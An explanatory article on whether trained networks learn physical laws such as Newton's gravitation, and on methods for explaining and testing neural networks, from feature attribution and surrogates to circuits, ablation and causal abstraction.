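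PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, which it normally measures by counting the variables, constants and operations. Scientists then decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler formula. Cranmer points out that Kepler did much the same thing by hand when he found his third law in Tycho Brahe's observations. Simplicity also depends on the reader, since a function that particle physicists use every day may look strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users define complexity themselves.

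Vafa and colleagues ran PySR on five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies. None of the resulting formulas resembles Newton's law, in which m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them:

| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
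| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas omit distance, and none contains both masses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not a good one exists. The formulas are probably five failed attempts to summarise predictions that follow no simple law.

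A control experiment makes it unlikely that PySR was at fault. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a very simple method that was given the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the network had to work out the state from positions. The size of the force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's path reveals very little about its mass because a heavier planet would follow almost the same path around the star. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data.

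Two other results don't have this problem. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces separately for each planet, so its mass made no difference, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly, so their masses can be worked out from their paths. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/e^r, in which the force correctly gets weaker with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

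### Legal moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. The state here is the arrangement of discs on the board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while a transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not given the transformer any preference for rules based on the board.

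The network seems instead to have learned which moves are legal, which is all its training required. Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

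The training still taught the network something useful about the board. In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to tell which colour had more discs. One that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. A network can gain a lot of information about a system's state without organising everything it learns around that state.

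### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a simplified version of the orbit experiment and found that a few changes to the transformer determined which theory it learned.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates, so that nearby places had similar inputs from the beginning. A network given 7,000 bins starts out treating them as unrelated symbols, and has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

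This created a new problem when the network had to continue an orbit by itself, because each prediction became part of the input for the next. Small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact. In symbols, the network f learned to minimise

Σ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

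where rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets how strong the noise is. This taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful.

The last change was to the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's laws need only two. The step from the previous position to the current one gives the planet's velocity, and without gravity the planet would simply repeat that step. Gravity bends the path towards the star, so for a star of mass M at the origin and a short time Δt between observations,

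rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GMrₜΔt²/|rₜ|³

Older positions add nothing to this calculation, but they are very useful for fitting an ellipse to the planet's path and predicting its next positions along it.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes to read the gravitational force and measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width, from the networks' internal activity. With a context length of 2, the probes' R² was about 0.999 for the force but only about 0.9 for the ellipse. With a context length of 100, it was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse. The network with the short context had apparently learned something like Newton's theory, and the one with the long context something like Kepler's.

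The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out the errors in them, whereas an error in either of the last two positions distorts a force calculated from them. So two accurate networks can contain different theories, and a scientist who chose between these two by accuracy would have picked the less fundamental theory. The Keplerian network's advantage probably depends on the data. The simulated planets move in perfect ellipses, but real planets disturb one another, so fixed ellipses would become less accurate over long periods.

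In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu compares the Keplerian network to a person who can predict the path of a ball without knowing any equations. Liu concludes that several models of the world can work equally well when there is only one task, and expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's theory, because fitting ellipses is useless for chaotic motion. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) provides some support for this idea. It found that networks trained on more physical systems tended to converge on the same theory, although they sometimes split into groups with different ones.

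Liu and colleagues' results do not show that Vafa and colleagues' network had learned Kepler's laws. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks with continuous coordinates, and they agree that the original design, with its thousands of bins, had failed to learn even a proper map of space. Their probes also can show only that a force is readable from a network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it in a new task.

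In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested transformers on new tasks. The transformers still predicted binned positions but had some extra help with the physics. In one version, the network was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the earth to the sun).

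They then fine-tuned several versions on a few correct forces. The best one used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal activity should change as a planet moved. The directions of its predicted forces scored 0.54 for agreement with the true directions, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. This was still far from Newton's law. The extra training also made the forecasts more accurate but less consistent with physics in one respect, because angular momentum varied more along the predicted orbits when it should have stayed constant.

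### Recovering the law by building in assumptions

Three years before Vafa and colleagues' experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues obtained Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used 30 years of data on 31 bodies in the real solar system: the sun, the planets and the larger moons.

Lemos and colleagues designed their network to resemble a calculation in mechanics. For every pair of bodies, a small neural network took their relative position and output the force between them as a vector. The forces on the two bodies were always equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The model then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. Under Newton's second law, F = ma, that number is the body's mass. They trained the masses and the small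 network's weights together, and rotated the data at random so that the network would not learn to treat one direction in space differently from another.

They then ran PySR on the small network alone. Of more than 100 million formulas it tried, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −GM₁M₂r/|r|³

where r is the arrow from one body to the other. This is Newton's law, because dividing an arrow of length |r| by |r|³ leaves a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The masses from the original training were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula in place of the small network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

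The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose forecasts drifted from the true orbits after several months. Here the more fundamental theory was more accurate, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Real moons circle planets that are themselves circling the sun, so no single ellipse describes their paths, and a law that covers every pair of bodies has a clear advantage.

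Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method worked only because they built in so much physics. The network didn't have to discover that forces exist, that they act between pairs of bodies or that they cause acceleration. The remaining task was to find how the force depends on mass and distance. That is still a substantial discovery, and Newton also had his laws of motion when he derived the law of gravitation. Liu and colleagues assumed much less, since continuous coordinates, noise and a short context contain no information about gravity. But their result was a network from which the force could be read, which is less than a formula.

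### Knowing what to look for

All these researchers knew Newton's law before they started. Vafa and colleagues must specify a theory before they can test whether a network is biased towards it, which they list as a limitation. Liu and colleagues chose a context length of 2 because they knew the form of Newton's equations, and trained probes for force because they knew that force mattered. An astronomer in 1650, before Newton's law was known, would have had little reason to probe the same network for force.

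A probe reads a force from the network as a number for each position of each planet. To get from these numbers to a law of gravitation, someone would still have to work out that they are proportional to the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and then check that the same relationship holds for moons and falling apples. Liu and colleagues say that turning what the network contains into an equation would require a further step, such as symbolic regression.

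Vafa told MIT that if a network does well in cases where the truth is known, people can trust it more where the truth is unknown. Such tests are useful for comparing ways of training networks. But a method that finds a law as short as Newton's could still fail on protein folding, where nobody could recognise the right answer on sight.

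## The kinds of explanation offered for a neural network

Researchers have explained the orbit networks in different ways. Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to a network's outputs, while Liu and colleagues read forces and ellipses from internal activity. There are many other ways to explain a network, partly because people want to know different things. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a mole as cancerous and a doctor asks why. The doctor might want to know which parts of the photograph mattered, or what changes to it would have made the label "harmless". A researcher might ask how the network processed the photograph to reach its answer, or how training led it to respond to ragged borders.

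Karimi (2026), in *Position*, groups explanation methods by whether the question concerns the data, the workings of the model or a single decision. These are easy to confuse. For example, Karimi counts "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world the data came from, although it sounds like a question about a hiring model.

### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest score is a gradient. Let f(x) be the network's output, such as its score for "cancerous", and let x₁, …, x_d be the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel. The gradient for input i is

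∂f/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the output rises when xᵢ rises slightly and the other inputs stay the same. Software finds all the gradients at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does in training. The result is one number per pixel, usually displayed as a heat map called a saliency map. Most saliency maps highlight the evidence for the label the network chose. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes these from contrastive maps, which address why the network chose one label rather than another. One way to make a contrastive map is to take the gradient of the difference between the two labels' scores, so that a pixel that raises both equally drops out.

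Gradients miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. If a ragged border has already pushed the score as high as it will go, making the border slightly more ragged changes nothing, and the gradient is zero. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients as the photograph gradually fades in:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

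These scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. But they depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A pixel that is the same in both images gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline the darkest parts of a mole would score close to zero, however much the network relied on them.

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time in a random order, and each gets the average amount by which their arrival raises the winnings. For a network, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the output:

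φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, minus the output when none are, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who adds nothing gets nothing, and the shares from two games can be added together. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

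A network cannot normally run with an input missing, so someone has to decide how to represent the missing input. One option is to fill the gap with values from other cases, even if they don't fit the remaining inputs. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 15 kilograms. The other option is to use only values that are plausible given the remaining inputs, but this can give credit to an input the model ignores. If two inputs are always equal and the model uses only one of them, each gets half the credit, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report theirs.

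### A simpler model that gives similar answers

Another way to explain a complicated model is to fit a simple one, usually called a surrogate, to its outputs. The formulas that PySR produced for the orbit network were surrogates. A surrogate for the whole model may be too inaccurate to be useful, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate only to the model's behaviour near a single input.

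To explain how a model classified an email, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to those outputs, counting the copies most similar to the original more heavily. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the original model f, πₓ is the weight given to each copy according to its similarity to the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

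Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that, for one post, the model had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The model would probably have failed on posts from anywhere else.

LIME can miss features too, such as those spread across a whole image. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no single patch is responsible. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, even when the model is accurate.

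Surrogates and Shapley values are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that if the altered copies are weighted by

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|)]

then the weights in the fitted sum are exactly the Shapley values. Here M is the number of inputs, |z| is how many of them copy z keeps, and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The formula gives infinite weight to the copy with everything and the copy with nothing, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

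### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. To find such an explanation, software searches for the input x′ closest to the original input x, under a chosen measure of distance, for which the model's output f(x′) equals the desired output y′.

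The measure of distance determines which changes count as small, and more than one counterfactual is often useful. The applicant might also have got the loan by asking for less money. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. They were concerned with people affected by automated decisions, including their rights under European law. These people can use a counterfactual without knowing how the model works internally. But a counterfactual describes only the model. If a lender's model gave higher scores to Capricorns, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in January" could be a correct explanation, even though star signs don't affect whether people repay their debts.

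### One example in full: AND and OR

Suppose one bank lends to people who have both a steady income and a deposit, and another lends to people who have at least one of them. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has a steady income and x₂ be 1 if they have a deposit, with each 0 otherwise. The first bank's model computes x₁ AND x₂, and the second's computes x₁ OR x₂. An applicant with both, (1, 1), gets a loan from either bank. We can compare how different methods explain that decision, using an applicant with neither, (0, 0), as the baseline.

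To find the Shapley value of the income, we add the income and the deposit in both possible orders and average what the income adds. Under AND, the income adds 0 if it comes first, because the applicant still has no deposit, and 1 if it comes second, so the average is 0.5. Under OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so the average is again 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the deposit under each rule, so the two banks have the same Shapley values.

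A linear surrogate fitted to all four possible applicants, with equal weight on each, is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ for AND and 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ for OR. The two surrogates differ only in their intercepts, and each is wrong by 0.25 for every applicant. With Lundberg and Lee's weights, the intercepts are also the same, because both surrogates must equal 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1).

Gradients require outputs for values between 0 and 1, so we write AND as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The gradient for x₁ is x₂ for AND and 1 − x₂ for OR, so at (1, 1) the gradients are (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. This distinguishes the banks, but the zeros wrongly suggest that neither the income nor the deposit mattered to the second bank. The gradients also depend on how we fill in the values between 0 and 1. The function x₁²x₂² gives the same answer as AND for all four applicants, but its gradients at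 (1, 1) are (2, 2). Integrated gradients average x₂ and 1 − x₂ along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which again gives 0.5 for both inputs at both banks.

| Explanation of the output at (1, 1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Weights of the linear surrogate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradients | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Smallest change that flips the output | Either input | Both inputs |

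The counterfactuals show the difference most clearly. The first bank would refuse an applicant who lost either the income or the deposit, while the second would refuse only if the applicant lost both. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Each input is necessary but not sufficient for a loan at the first bank, and sufficient but not necessary at the second. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives a similar example from language, the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative.

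The Shapley values correctly divide the credit for an output, since the two inputs contribute equally in both banks. But very different mechanisms can produce the same scores, because a Shapley value combines what an input does alone with its share of what it does jointly with others. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that joint effects are split evenly among the inputs involved. Under AND, neither input does anything alone, and each gets half of a joint effect of 1. Under OR, each input is worth 1 alone, but the joint effect is −1 because having both is no better than having one, so each input again scores 1/2.

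A different baseline can distinguish the two banks, but the user has to know to try it. If we compare the applicant with someone who has an income but no deposit, the Shapley values are (0, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. With 200 inputs, there are far too many baselines and combinations to check, and the methods can disagree badly. Mothilal and colleagues studied a model with more than 200 inputs that predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. A counterfactual method ranked information from triage highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, ranked demographic details highest.

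### Concepts, features and circuits

All the methods so far relate inputs to outputs, but others examine what happens in between. One of the earlier ones, TCAV, tests whether a concept chosen by people, such as "striped", affects a network's answers. Researchers collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record one layer's activity for each photograph. They find the direction in that activity that best separates the two sets. Then they measure the share of zebra photographs for which moving the activity slightly toward "striped" would raise the "zebra" score. This can show that stripes matter, but it can't reveal that the network uses a concept nobody thought to test.

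Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a network computes its outputs, tries to find the network's own concepts, called features. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector, a part of a vision network that becomes active when the picture contains a curve. But many individual units respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network has more features than units. Researchers therefore usually define a feature as a direction in the network's activity, which can involve many units.

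A popular tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity h of one layer of the first. It computes

z = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

and training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzⱼ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activity, and the second rewards using as few features as possible for each input. The result is a long list of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. People, or another AI system, then look at the inputs that activate each one most and give it a name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to propose before they could look for them.

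A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Researchers often look for circuits by running a network on two similar inputs, copying one internal value from the first run into the second, and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, that value is probably part of the circuit. The result is a diagram of the parts and how they affect each other, like a biologist's description of a mechanism.

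A circuit immediately shows the difference between AND and OR. A single unit can compute AND as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are present. Circuits can also differ when the outputs are identical. Here are two ways to compute OR:

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first network uses one unit to detect that both inputs are missing. The second uses two units, one to add the inputs and the other to subtract the excess. They give the same output for all inputs between 0 and 1, so comparing their gradients, Shapley values or counterfactuals in that range could not distinguish them.

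The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. At the computational level, both networks compute OR. The algorithmic level covers which of the two methods each one uses, and the implementation level covers the arithmetic that the computer chips carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know almost everything about a network's implementation, and they want mechanistic interpretability to find the algorithm.

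### The model's own account

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model generates its explanation as it does any other text, one token at a time from the conversation so far. The result is easier to read than a circuit diagram, but it need not draw on the calculation that led to the answer, so researchers have to test whether the two match. Even an accurate explanation can leave out what matters. For example, "Because the applicant had both an income and a deposit" could be a true explanation of a loan approval whether the bank required both or only one of them.

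Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more closely connected to the answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses it as input for the tokens that follow. However, some of the calculation may never appear in it.

### How training produced the behaviour

None of these methods explains why the network came to work as it does. Explaining that requires looking at its training. One approach estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The most direct way is to remove an example, train the network again and see how the output changes. Retraining for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the change from gradients.

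Sometimes counting words in the training data is enough to explain why a model relies on one of them. In the newsgroup data, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME showed that the model relied on the word, and the count explains why it learned to.

A more general explanation describes the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure, without mentioning the final weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that this is the best way to understand networks, at least for now. Students understand the code that defines and trains an image classifier, which can be under 100 lines, but nobody could say how the trained network tells cats from dogs.

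Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a trained network may have no short description. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but centuries of writing about Go have not produced a few rules for playing it well. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because the network has to store thousands of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

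This is a good argument against a short description of everything a network does, but a weaker one against a short description of one thing it does, since the circuit for detecting curves need not include anything about clowns. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also suggests looking for a middle way. Only some sets of weights work well, and these may share properties that would allow a more compact description than a full list of the weights.

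### Mechanisms or laws of learning

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording could offer recipes for training networks but few laws about what those recipes would produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such laws are now emerging. They call the future theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to predict averages and totals rather than the value of each weight.

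Some of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. If we remove the non-linear functions from a network, then under suitable starting conditions it learns each pattern in the data separately. The strength u with which it has learned a pattern changes according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the pattern's true strength in the data. When u is small, it grows at a rate of about 2s, so a pattern that is twice as strong grows about twice as fast. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones.

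Measurements of realistic networks provide other evidence. When training uses all the data at every step, the loss typically curves more and more sharply around the current weights until the curvature reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The curvature then stays near that value. A one-dimensional example shows part of the reason. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each step changes the weight from w to (1 − ηλ)w. When λ is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so the network cannot settle there. Researchers still lack a full explanation of why the curvature rises.

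Scaling laws describe how a network's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, but nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from first principles. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is far from explaining a whole language model, but reply that parts of it are already useful. For instance, engineers can choose a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one, provided they scale the other settings according to the theory.

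These laws explain different things from mechanisms, so they do not replace them. The same network, trained by the same procedure, could learn either AND or OR, depending on the labels in its data. A law that applied equally to both cases could not explain why a particular applicant got a loan. If we also knew the data, we could work out which function the network had learned, but not necessarily which of the two circuits for OR it used. A complete diagram of the circuit, however, would not explain why training had produced that circuit instead of the other.

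Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability and learning mechanics as compatible. They compare the first to biology and the second to physics, and hope that a theory of training will explain circuits as evolution explains organisms. The orbit experiments are a small example of how this could work. Liu and colleagues found that a network's context length affected whether it learned something like Newton's forces or something like Kepler's ellipses. They had to look inside the networks to discover this fact about training.

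## Testing whether an explanation describes what the network does

An explanation can correctly predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them, as the two circuits for OR illustrate. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps in between to match. Researchers can check those steps only by measuring or changing what happens inside the network.

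### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a valid mechanistic explanation has to be about the model, refer to real parts of it, describe how causes lead to the output, and be falsifiable.

A chatbot consists of a language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, and software that picks the tokens and may provide tools such as a calculator. An explanation of that software does not explain the model. For example, "it used the calculator" might explain why a chatbot multiplied two large numbers correctly, but not what the network computed.

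An explanation can give a cause for each step and still refer to something that doesn't exist. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen, but there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but doesn't explain how they make it heavy. Correlations and purposes also leave out the steps. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, probably because hot weather increases both, and "the heart exists to pump blood" omits the valves and muscles that do the pumping.

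An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it is wrong. Suppose someone claims that a network labels moles according to its overall impression of them. Whatever happens when researchers alter a photograph, that person can reply that the overall impression changed, or that it didn't. The claim that the network relies on a mole's ragged border is falsifiable, because if it is true, smoothing the border should change the label.

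The requirement that an explanation refer to real parts is the most disputed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true set of parts. Sparse autoencoders divide the same activity into more or fewer features depending on the settings researchers choose, and nobody has a principled way to decide which division is correct. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where organs, cells and molecules are all real parts of an animal. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. This loosens the requirement, but a supposed part would still fail it if changing that part had no effect.

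### What a probe can read

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents something, such as a ragged border. The activity has to carry information about the border, the network has to use that information, and changing the activity has to be able to make the network mistake a smooth border for a ragged one. Researchers can test these criteria by using probes, removing parts of the network and replacing internal values, with each test providing stronger evidence than the one before.

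A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. If a bank's network receives each applicant's age but ignores it when deciding on loans, a probe may still read the age perfectly from the first layer. This may be why Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force fairly well even from the network that had apparently learned Kepler's ellipses. The force depends on the planet's position, so a probe can estimate it even if the network never calculates it.

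### Removing a part

Ablation is a way to test whether a network uses a particular part. Researchers remove the part, for example by fixing its value at zero, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part probably matters, but the part may matter even if the output stays the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show how removing one unit at a time can mislead. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged because the other still carries the input. Someone who tested the units this way would conclude that neither did anything, although nothing else in the network carries the input to the output. Large language models also have such backups, and researchers call this the hydra effect.

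Another way to test a proposed circuit is to keep it and remove everything else. Here A alone reproduces every output, and so does B alone, so two incomplete explanations pass. We can detect them by forcing a unit to take a value it would not normally have. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the correct one.

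### Replacing an internal value

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used replacement to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly completes it with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

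Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features in place of its ordinary units. They used it to graph which features affected which others for this sentence. The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. But a graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it on the original.

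They first suppressed the "Dallas" features, which made the "Texas" features less active and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the "Texas" features hardly changed, but the features that prompt the model to name a capital became less active. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have led to Sacramento.

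In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that the model would choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

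These tests have limits. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in a way that guaranteed some of the internal effects would agree with the graph, so they give more weight to changes in the model's output. They got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the sentences and questions they tried, and chose their published examples from those. The Dallas experiment shows that the model can reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

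### Matching the network to an algorithm

The Dallas experiment tested one intermediate step. Causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm, a simple causal model in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The algorithm matches the network if changing any of its variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network. In symbols, for every input x and every permitted intervention i on the algorithm A, with i′ the corresponding intervention on the network N,

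N(x, i′) = A(x, i)

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items and must answer yes if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm compares the first two items, compares the last two, and then checks whether the results agree. For the colours red, red, blue, blue, both comparisons give "equal", and for red, green, blue, green, both give "unequal", so the answer is yes in each case. Suppose we run the algorithm on the first list but take the result of the first comparison from the second list. The comparisons are then "unequal" and "equal", so the answer is no. If the network works like the algorithm, copying the corresponding activity from its run on the second list into its run on the first should also change its answer to no, even though both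 original answers were yes.

The activity corresponding to a variable in the algorithm can be hard to find because it may involve many of the network's units. Researchers therefore use an invertible alignment map φ to convert a layer's activity h into new coordinates z = φ(h). They assign some of these coordinates, z_V, to a variable V of the algorithm. To intervene, they replace z_V with its value for another input and convert the result back into layer activity. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's.

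The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which they do match:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(N(xᵢ; z_V ← z_V(x′ᵢ)), A(xᵢ; V ← V(x′ᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the original input, x′ᵢ is the input that supplies the new value, the arrow means "set to", and 1(a, b) is again 1 if a and b match and 0 otherwise. Researchers calculate the score on swaps they did not use to train φ.

### How a flexible map makes the test trivial

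Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated φ can be. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
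- The steps of the algorithm can fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

A complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each layer still contains all the information about the input, so the map can identify both inputs involved in a swap and produce whatever activity leads to the algorithm's answer. The match is then no evidence of how the network normally works.

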